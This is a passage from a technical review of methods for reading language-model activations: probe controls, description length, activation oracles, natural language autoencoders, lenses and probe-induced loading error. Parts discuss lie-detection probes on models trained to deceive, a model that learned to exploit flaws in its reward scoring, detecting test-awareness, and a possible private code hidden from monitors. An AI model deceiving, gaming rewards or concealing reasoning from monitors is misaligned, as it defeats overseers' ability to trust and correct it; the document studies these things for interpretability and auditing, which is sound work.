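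Pimentel and colleagues proposed a related control, called a control function, that removes the context from each activation and keeps only the identity of the word. The gain is the extra information in the full activation. They used this kind of control when they compared BERT with fastText on part-of-speech labelling, where BERT led in only five of eleven languages. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the estimated gain was positive in every language, but BERT had at most 12% more information than the control.

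Zhu and Rudzicz argue that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent ways to choose a probe. They compared selectivity with gain across all their probe configurations and reported high agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean the same order. They note that the accuracy and loss versions of a single control correlate about as much. These correlations are still weak, so a probe that looks good under one control could easily look mediocre under the other.

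### Description length

Final accuracy doesn't show how much a probe had to learn to reach it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this as the length of a message. Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

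One method, the online code, does this without sending any weights.

1. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far. They start from the same random weights, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next, larger batch.
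4. They retrain and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the description length.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four kinds, and each of the 100 labels in the first batch takes 2 bits. If the probe quickly finds a rule and the other 900 take 0.2 bits each, the total is 380 bits. If it has to memorise each word separately and they take 1.5 bits each, the total is 1,550 bits, even if the probe reaches the same accuracy after seeing all the data. The other method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, and uses more bits for weights that need to be precise.

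Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives the code lengths they obtained with the variational method, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First contextual | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
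| Second contextual | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the word embeddings, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, so a probe can't distinguish the noun "run" from the verb, but the word's random tag never changes. The code is still longer for the random tags because they are harder to learn. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the first contextual layer, the probe started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer and kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

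Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs on the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was longer for the random tags in all ten. When Voita and Titov changed only the probe's random starting point, the first contextual layer sometimes had higher accuracy than the second and sometimes lower, but it always had a shorter description length.

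This contradicts the ranking by selectivity. But if you subtract the real code length from the control code length, the second layer is ahead again, by 509 to 385. Both reversals happen because random tags are harder to learn from the second layer. The choice of ranking therefore depends on whether making words harder to recognise should count in the second layer's favour, which you can't decide from either measure.

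Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose weights above the embeddings were random. For predicting parts of speech from the first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one, while the online code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The online and variational coding methods usually gave consistent results. In one notable exception, which used the second layer to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for the trained model, but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one.

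A short code means the probe found a regularity easily, but it doesn't show that the model had already computed the property. Lee and Kondor's quadratic probe would have a short code even though it compares the two features itself.

### Text-only baselines

A probe's labels may be predictable from superficial features of the text. To check this, a researcher can train an ordinary text classifier on the same examples and labels, without the model's activations.

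*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports controls for probes that predict three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or reasoning, and whether fulfilling it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. Linear probes on four language models got all three right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 test requests, while guessing would succeed one time in eight. Classifiers that used word counts, short strings of letters or a separate sentence-embedding model scored 83.3–86.0% on the same requests, so most of what the probes achieved was possible from the wording alone.

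Choo and colleagues then tested 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. Accuracy fell to 58.2–62.3% for the probes and 35.9–38.6% for the text classifiers. The wider gap is good evidence that the probes used more than the cues available to these classifiers, but the fall in the probes' accuracy shows that they were still sensitive to wording.

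A text-only baseline can't rule out every shortcut. The text determines the activations, so a sufficiently good text classifier would match any probe. The probed language models are also much larger than the baseline models, and a probe might combine general information about language in their activations into an answer that the probed model never computed. Language models generated many of the requests, and Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain stylistic clues to the labels.

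Testing on a new source can expose such clues. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict the language level of learners' essays from nine collections in seven languages. Their baseline used only an essay's length and its average sentence and word lengths. They scored agreement with the official levels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the training and test essays came from the same collections, the probes averaged 0.587, which was 0.141 above the baseline. On a collection left out of training, they averaged 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline.

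The collection an essay came from was a strong clue to its level. Only 2 of the 806 essays in the Italian collection were above the intermediate level B1, and only 1 of the 488 in one of the English collections was below it. A probe could therefore guess the level well by recognising the language or the essay topic, without judging the writing. A probe that did this would also score well on an ordinary held-out set, because the set contains the same clues.

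### Shuffled labels and common answers

A control with shuffled labels can expose a different shortcut if the test inputs are new to the probe. Nadaf (2026) used one in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a study of function vectors. These are directions that, when added to a model's activations, make it perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. To find out whether the answers were already readable from the activations without the added vector, Nadaf trained probes with one hidden layer for 12 tasks and six models, and counted a probe as correct if the answer was among its top ten guesses.

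Nadaf trained a control for each probe on the same activations, but with the answers shuffled among the inputs. He accepted a result only if the probe's score was at least 0.05 above the control's. The test words never appeared in training, so memorising the answer for each word didn't help, as it does in Hewitt and Liang's control. A control could still get answers right by learning which ones are common.

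Probes that named an object's colour scored 0.82–0.88 on the six models, which would normally count as a success, but their controls scored 0.88–0.99. There are only a few common colours, so a probe can list ten of them for every object and usually include the right one. The rule rejected all six results. In contrast, a probe that named a word's first letter from one version of Gemma scored 0.912 against 0.346 for its control, so label frequency can't explain its success.

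Rejecting a result does not show that the information is absent. The controls scored 0.88 or higher, so even a perfect colour probe could beat them by at most 0.12, and in the worst case by only 0.01. Nadaf counts three of the colour results as cases where no decoder could find the answer, but a test that accepts ten guesses is a weak basis for that conclusion. Counting only the first guess would leave more room for a real difference to appear.

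### Two properties with identical training labels

A probe can pass all these controls and still measure the wrong property. If two properties have the same label in every training example, the training data can't determine which one the probe has learned to read.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the answer that the rules require is always the true value, so a researcher who trains a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies would get the same probe by using the required answers as labels.

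Jayabahu trained such a probe on a Gemma model that had learned, through rewards, to lie to rivals every time. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC for the true value averaged 0.006 over three training runs. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the probe ranks almost every case backwards, which still takes nearly perfect information, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. Because the required answer here is always the opposite of the truth, the probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1, which makes its AUC for the required answer 0.994.

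When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, its AUC for the true value was 1.000, so a linear probe could still read it from the activations. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies.

A smaller probe wouldn't solve the problem, because both properties are easy to read. A control task would measure how well the probe can memorise, which isn't the issue. Testing on held-out conversations with allies wouldn't help either. Jayabahu gave a Llama model several differently worded instructions to lie to rivals, then compared two truth probes trained on conversations with allies under different wordings. Under one of the wordings, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one had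 an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

In this case, the probe may correctly read a property that the model represents, but not the one the researcher intended to measure. In the VIM's terms, the quantity measured differs from the measurand. The researcher can fix this by including examples in which the two properties differ, but must first think of the second property. Jayabahu also assigned new letters to the two answers in every conversation, so that the probe couldn't succeed by reading which letter the model was about to write.

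For lie detection, the remedy requires labelled examples of the model lying, which may not exist if nobody has caught the model lying. The game also states the secret value in the prompt, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than the model's belief. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe on Gemma could then read the value only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models lied reliably in that version.

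### Matching the control to the fault

The controls complement each other, since each leaves some explanations open. The signs in the table are reasons to doubt a probe's result, but their absence doesn't prove that the result is correct.

| Control | Fault it can expose | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe memorises labels word by word | Control accuracy is close to real accuracy |
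| Untrained copy of the model | The probe learns the task from input that any network passes on | The untrained copy scores about as well as the trained model |
| Activations reduced to word identity | The probe needs only the word, not its context | The full activations give little or no gain |
| Description length | The probe needs a lot of data or capacity to succeed | The code is long despite high accuracy |
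| Text-only classifier | The labels follow from the wording | The classifier scores about as well as the probe |
| Test on a new source | The probe recognises where the text came from | The score falls on the new source |
| Shuffled labels with new test inputs | The probe guesses common answers | The control scores as well as the real probe |
| Examples in which two properties differ | The probe reads another property with the same training labels | The score falls on those examples, possibly far below chance |

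## Reading activations with a second language model

The probes in those control experiments started with random weights and could output only labels from a fixed list. Newer methods use a second language model, usually a copy of the one under study, to read activations and output text. As a language model, it already contains a lot of general knowledge before it receives any activations.

Like the earlier probes, the reader model works on copied activations in a separate run, so it causes no loading error even when it has the same weights as the model being read. But it is much more susceptible to instrument bias, because it can give a correct answer that depends little on the activation.

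### Asking questions about an activation

Two forerunners appeared in 2024. In one of them, Patchscopes, the researcher copies the activation of a text's last token and inserts it into the reader model as it processes a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is" (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025). The reader model needs no training for this if it is a copy of the model under study. Researchers usually repeat the insertion at every layer of the reader model and accept the result if any answer is right, so a model with 32 layers produces 32 answers, of which only one has to be right.

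In LatentQA, the reader trains on questions whose answers the researcher already knows. For example, the model under study receives an instruction to talk like a pirate. The reader gets activations from the conversation, without the text, and has to describe the assistant's tone.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on a wider mix of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of trainable additions to its weights.

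1. The researcher copies one or more activations from a layer of the model under study.
2. The oracle's prompt contains the layer's number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each copied activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder. It first scales v to the same length as h, so the result is h + |h| × v / |v|. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), the oracle continues with (3, 9).
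4. The oracle writes an answer. During training, each error adjusts the trainable additions.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment, language or truth. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, took only 10 GPU-hours. The oracle has about two million times as many weights as a linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers.

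### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which are hard to write when nobody knows what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids the need for such questions by training two models together. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

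The reconstructor is a copy of the model's earlier layers. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the activation it ends up with reflects a prompt with a description inside, not the original text, so a trained matrix and a constant convert one into the other. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller errors. The score for the pair is

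1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so both models were first trained on summaries of text snippets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of the snippet. This training brought the score to about 0.3–0.4. However, the verbaliser learned some of what it writes from another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

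The score rewards a good reconstruction, which doesn't require true or even readable sentences. The verbaliser could develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions. Many claims were still false. For a text on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims, and the rate of false claims hardly changed during training.

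Descriptions can become less useful even as the reconstruction score improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how often an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model was about to answer. The frequency rose early in training, then fell while the reconstruction kept improving.

### Answering from the text alone

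Suppose the model under study has just read "United States", and the reader has to name the currency from the activation. The model may have already retrieved "dollar", or the activation may contain only the country and the reader may supply the currency from its own earlier training. In terms of V-information, the set of permitted readers includes one that can map almost any country to its currency. A control task wouldn't detect this, because the reader learned the currencies before it was trained on activations.

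Li and colleagues call information privileged if it is available from the model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. To find out whether existing tests require privileged information, they used six kinds of question, such as what a country's currency is or which sport an athlete plays. They compared both earlier methods with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy.

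| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Next, they checked whether a reader could recover the text from the activations. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave an ordinary Llama the rebuilt text and the question. This method averaged 64% across the six kinds of question, compared with 61% for the LatentQA reader on the same layer. The readers may not work by rebuilding the text, but if a text-only model does equally well on a test, that test can't show that the readers do anything more.

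Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain evidence that another model could use. Some of Qwen's gain might come from the verbaliser's extra training in describing texts, which the ordinary Qwen never had. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen with similar training in describing texts directly.

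The same autoencoder made little progress on determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite an earlier study in which several activation readers, including autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt changes no better than a model given only the transcript.

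### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues also wrote biographies of fictional people, trained the model under study on them, and gave the reader activations from questions about these people. In one version, the facts fitted each person's name, so someone with a Spanish-sounding name might come from Spain. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, they invented the names, countries and foods. The table shows, for Llama, how often each method named the right country.

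| Facts in the biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% would look like a success without the other rows. When Li and colleagues gave the readers activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones, although that model had never learned the unshuffled facts, so the readers were mostly guessing from the name. The zeros are weaker evidence, because a reader that has never seen an invented word would have to spell it out from an activation.

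Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which leaves less room for other explanations. They taught the invented facts to the reader and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned them. An accurate translation of the activations would have scored zero. Across six attributes, Patchscopes scored 24–50% and the LatentQA reader 12–45%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but no answer, right or wrong, could have come from the model under study.

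Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles with the shuffled design and got a better result. They taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave an oracle the activations for "My name is" followed by a name. The oracle had trained only on the original model's activations and had never learned the facts. On three open models, it answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given food or sport, so always guessing the same one would be correct about 3–5% of the time. Some of the oracle's answers must therefore have come from the activations.

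The models themselves could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about the people, so the oracle recovered only a small part of what the models had learned. But the activations for a name alone may not include the person's favourite food. Karvonen and colleagues note that even a linear probe trained for the purpose reached only 25% on a related dataset.

Shared knowledge also complicates a striking autoencoder result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers. Its training texts included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those flaws. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the texts used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights already held information about the study. The researchers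 acknowledge this and interpret the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge. That may be enough for an auditor looking for a hidden goal, but it doesn't show that a particular activation contained the study's name.

A cleaner design would start the autoencoder from the unaltered model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests this is practical, because autoencoders for an original model also worked on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in reconstruction score.

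### The same words with different activations

If a reader uses the activation, its answer should change when the activation changes. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested this with 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one incomplete one. For example, one might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its area. They chose 54 neutral fragments from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for the same words after a complete problem and after an incomplete one.

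The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and 59% of the time it reported something missing when nothing was. Either it did not use the difference between the activations, or the activations for those few words differed too little. Training a linear probe to distinguish the two versions would have helped determine which explanation was right.

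Jakkli and colleagues also ran an oracle without activations. Qwen models know about events that the Chinese government censors, but often refuse to discuss them or lie about them. On Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle sometimes revealed more of the censored information without activations than with them. Training a copy of Qwen as an oracle had apparently loosened its restrictions. An auditor who saw only the run with activations could easily have mistaken the oracle's own knowledge for a hidden belief of the model under study.

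In another test, Jakkli and colleagues changed the reasoning before a fragment but kept the fragment the same. In reasoning that verified 17 × 23 = 391, for example, they replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" came right before the fragment. Whenever the oracle updated correctly, it repeated a nearby keyword like this. The researchers call this text inversion and point out that about 600,000 of the oracle's training examples reward it for predicting nearby words.

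Jakkli and colleagues found evidence in the oracle's favour. They added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations, too weakly for another language model to detect a change in the first model's text. The oracle still detected the shift, and the visible text couldn't have provided the answer. However, a deliberate addition may be easier to read than a model's ordinary reasoning.

### When the reader misses something

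The wording of the question can determine whether an oracle finds anything. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the oracle received activations from a passage in which the model had already stated its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. A question that listed the possible answers worked better still. Unless researchers test each wording on a known positive case, they can't tell whether a failure means that the property is absent or that the question was badly worded.

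The scoring method also affects the results. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), one oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its AUC was 0.83 because it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when that was the correct answer. Bauer and colleagues argue that this bias toward "No" largely explains Jakkli and colleagues' near-chance results. It can't explain all of them, since Jakkli and colleagues also measured an AUC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test.

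An oracle can even learn not to report information it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word without saying it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for one trained on a model with the same word. A linear probe could still find the word in the last oracle's own activations, so the information had reached it. A likely reason it didn't report the word more often is that the word was present in the background of every training example, so it never helped the oracle choose an answer.

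### Lenses with few or no trained parts

A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, from 2020, applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. It adds no weights of its own and isn't trained on labelled answers, so its only source of facts is the model under study.

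The weakness of the logit lens, as the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* explains, is the assumption that earlier layers arrange information in the same way as the last. The Jacobian lens corrects for this. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic released it in July 2026, according to the article *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026). The researcher measures how small changes to an activation a at a given layer change the final activation, then averages the results over many texts and positions to get a matrix, J. The lens computes

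softmax(W × J × a)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the last step reads the first as "cat" and the second as "dog". If the layers in between usually swap the two numbers, the logit lens reads (5, 0) as "cat". The Jacobian lens swaps them first and reads "dog".

For activations of 4,096 numbers, J has 16.8 million entries, which is more than the number of weights in many probes. But all of them come from measurements of the model under study, not from training on the right answers, so the lens has little opportunity to learn the task. Since J is an average, it can miss effects that depend on the particular text.

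Both lenses also miss information that a probe can find. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, used the Jacobian lens to predict whether a model in a grid maze would move up, down, left or right. The lens was right 26.6% of the time on one model and 33.2% on another, where chance is 25%. At the same layers, linear probes reached about 80% and 50% on the positions where the lens gave direction words the most probability, so the lens was good at finding where to put a probe.

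*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the logit lens, oracles and autoencoders as sources of text for an automatic monitor. The monitor can process all three kinds of text in the same way, but a wrong word from a lens and an invented sentence from an oracle have different causes, which can't be identified from the text alone.

### Controls for an answer in words

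An auditor who claims, based on the output of an oracle or autoencoder, that a model suspected it was being tested should also give the transcript to an ordinary copy of the model and ask it the same question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their quantitative tests. They reply that such a model could connect clues that the original had not connected at the time, whereas a verbaliser with a single activation has less to infer from. That is a reasonable argument for using one activation, but the verbaliser can still draw inferences from whatever text it recovers.

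The auditor should also run the reader without an activation, with a random activation of the same length, and with one from a run where the same words follow a different text. If the answer stays the same, the original activation probably had little effect on it. The auditor can estimate the rate of false alarms by running the reader on ordinary transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method flagged 2 of 50 coding conversations as containing signs that the model suspected a test, and both were about designing tests.

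The exact wording of a question to an oracle needs testing on one case where the answer is known to be yes and one where it is known to be no. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question, because the question suggests content that the reader model may make up. In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers, which supports the descriptions independently of the reader model.

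Repeating the reading helps with random errors. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time with a single activation. At least eight of ten samples agreed in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right. Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often guess and don't express uncertainty, and agreement between samples partly makes up for that. Agreement can't reveal a bias that affects every sample, however. When Jakkli and colleagues used an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

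## Training a model while the probe is attached

A probe changes a model's activations if its training signal reaches the weights that produce them. Activation oracles and autoencoders can't do this to the model under study, because they work on saved copies of its activations. But if a model and a probe train together without a stop-gradient, training moves the activations towards values that reduce the probe's loss. The probe then correctly reads activations that it helped to create. This is loading error like a voltmeter's, but it persists in the model's weights after the probe is removed, whereas a circuit's voltage recovers once the voltmeter is disconnected.

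### A toy calculation

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose an activation is a single number, h. Without a probe, training would bring it to h0. Moving it away from h0 makes the model's own task worse, by an amount that depends on the task's stiffness, k. The probe would do best if the activation were at some other value, t, and the researcher gives the probe's loss a weight of λ. Training then minimises

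½k(h − h0)² + ½λ(h − t)²

At the minimum, the slope is zero:

k(h − h0) + λ(h − t) = 0

Solving for h gives the shift that the probe causes:

h − h0 = (t − h0) × λ / (k + λ)

The activation moves a fraction λ / (k + λ) of the distance from h0 to t. This is the voltage-divider formula for loading error, with 1/k as the source impedance and 1/λ as the input impedance. If k is ten times λ, the shift is 9.09%, the same as for a voltmeter with ten times the source's resistance. At that ratio, if h0 is 2 and t is 13, the activation ends up at 3.

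A real activation has thousands of numbers, and the task holds some directions in place much more firmly than others. The table shows how far the activation moves towards t along directions of different stiffness.

| Stiffness k | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.09% | 0.99% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 9.09% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 90.9% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The bottom row describes a direction that does not affect the task loss, for instance because the later layers ignore it. With nothing to oppose the movement, the activation goes all the way to t for any λ above zero, and a smaller λ only slows it down. Each step of ordinary gradient descent covers a share of the remaining distance equal to λ times the step size. If that share is 0.0001, the activation covers 9.5% of the distance in 1,000 steps, 63% in 10,000 and 99.3% in 50,000. A short training run with a tiny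 λ could therefore look harmless when a longer one would not.

The model's own loss is a poor indicator of loading error. If t is one unit away and λ is 1, the 9.09% shift in the stiff direction (k = 10) adds about 0.04 to the task loss. The full shift in the free direction adds nothing, so a researcher who checks only the task loss will miss the larger change.

If the researcher removes the probe and continues training, the task pulls the activation back to h0 in any direction where k is above zero, but the activation stays at t in free directions.

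The calculation simplifies a lot. In a real network, many inputs share the same weights, so training can't move each activation separately. The probe is also learning, so t isn't fixed. For a linear probe that gives a probability p to a label y of 0 or 1, the training signal pushes the activation by (y − p) times the probe's weights. If the probe gives the right answer 99% probability, the push is 0.01 times its weights, compared with 0.5 times if it gives 50%. The push is strongest when the property is hard to read, which is also when the researcher is least sure that the model represents it.

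### Adapters trained with the probe

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured what a model loses when training changes it to suit a probe. They wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations while a language model is still writing. For training, they used about 25,000 answers whose names and other details Claude 4 Sonnet had checked by web search. A person who independently labelled 50 of these details agreed with Claude on 84%.

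The simplest detector was a linear probe near the end of a frozen model. A stronger version also used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weights of the layers before the probe. The original weights stay fixed, but the adapters change the activations that the probe reads. They also change the text, because the model generates it with the adapters switched on.

To limit the damage, Obeso and colleagues minimised

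(1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × protective loss

Here λ is the weight on protecting the model, so a larger λ means less loading, whereas in the toy calculation it meant more. They tried two protective losses, the ordinary next-token prediction loss and the KL divergence between the outputs of the adapted and original models. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, so 50% means equal quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

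| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen model | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no protection | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapters, KL loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
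| Adapters, KL loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without the KL loss, the adapters raised the detector's AUC by 0.040 but clearly worsened the model's own performance. With the KL loss at λ = 0.5, the detector kept 90% of that gain, while the KL divergence fell by 96%, to 0.0046. Obeso and colleagues recommend this kind of regularization for practical use.

The win rate of 52.8% probably doesn't mean the adapters improved the model. When Obeso and colleagues increased the weight on the KL loss from 0.9 to 0.9999, the win rate fell from 53.3% to 46.3%, although a higher weight should keep the model closer to the original. Differences of a few points therefore seem to have other causes. The KL divergence doesn't reliably indicate quality either, since the model with a divergence of 0.061 had a much better win rate than the two at about 0.05.

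The adapters helped less on mathematics problems, which were far from their training data. They raised the AUC on Llama-3.3-70B only from 0.864 to 0.875. At a 10% false alarm rate, the version with adapters caught fewer wrong answers than the plain linear probe (65% versus 69%).

Training a detector with little protection sometimes also changed what the model said about its own reliability. In one example, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave the wrong name for a referee. The adapted model was also wrong, but added that it couldn't confirm its answer. In another, an adapted Llama-3.1-8B cited studies of collagen for arthritis, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues present these cases as anecdotes and saw such changes only with the probe on the last layer. If the effect is real, the detector changes the rate of the errors it is supposed to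 detect. This may be welcome in a product, but it would distort an estimate of how often the original model makes things up.

The same adapters would cause no loading if they were put in a separate copy of the model that only reads the original's text. The copy would be a large and powerful probe, with all the associated risks of instrument bias. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that this would work well, since detectors trained on one model's answers usually lost only 0.02–0.04 of AUC on another model's. However, a second model would have to process every answer.

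### Small changes in output, large changes in activations

A KL divergence of 0.0046 means that the adapted model's predictions stayed close to the original's, but its activations could still have changed. The detectors with and without adapters both end in a linear probe, which scored 0.890 with adapters and 0.854 without them. If the adapters hadn't changed the activations, the two scores should have been about the same. The activations must therefore have changed in a way that made invented details easier for the probe to detect.

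The KL divergence can miss such changes partly because it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and a change in the activation raises its logit by 3. The probability rises about twentyfold, but the KL divergence is only 0.000016. The same increase in the logit of a token with a probability of one half gives a KL divergence of 0.86. An activation can therefore change a lot in directions that mainly affect unlikely tokens while the KL divergence stays small.

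Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have almost the same output probabilities but last activations that no linear map can match, however small a KL divergence you allow between them. When the probabilities are exactly the same, the last activations normally differ only by a change of coordinates, as in Lee and Kondor's theorem, so a linear probe can read the same things from both models.

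Two models can have nearly the same output distributions even if their clusters of activations are arranged differently. One way to construct such a pair is to make both models nearly certain of the same token for each input. As the models become more certain, less probability is left for the other tokens, so the KL divergence between their outputs shrinks towards zero, while the two arrangements stay as different as before.

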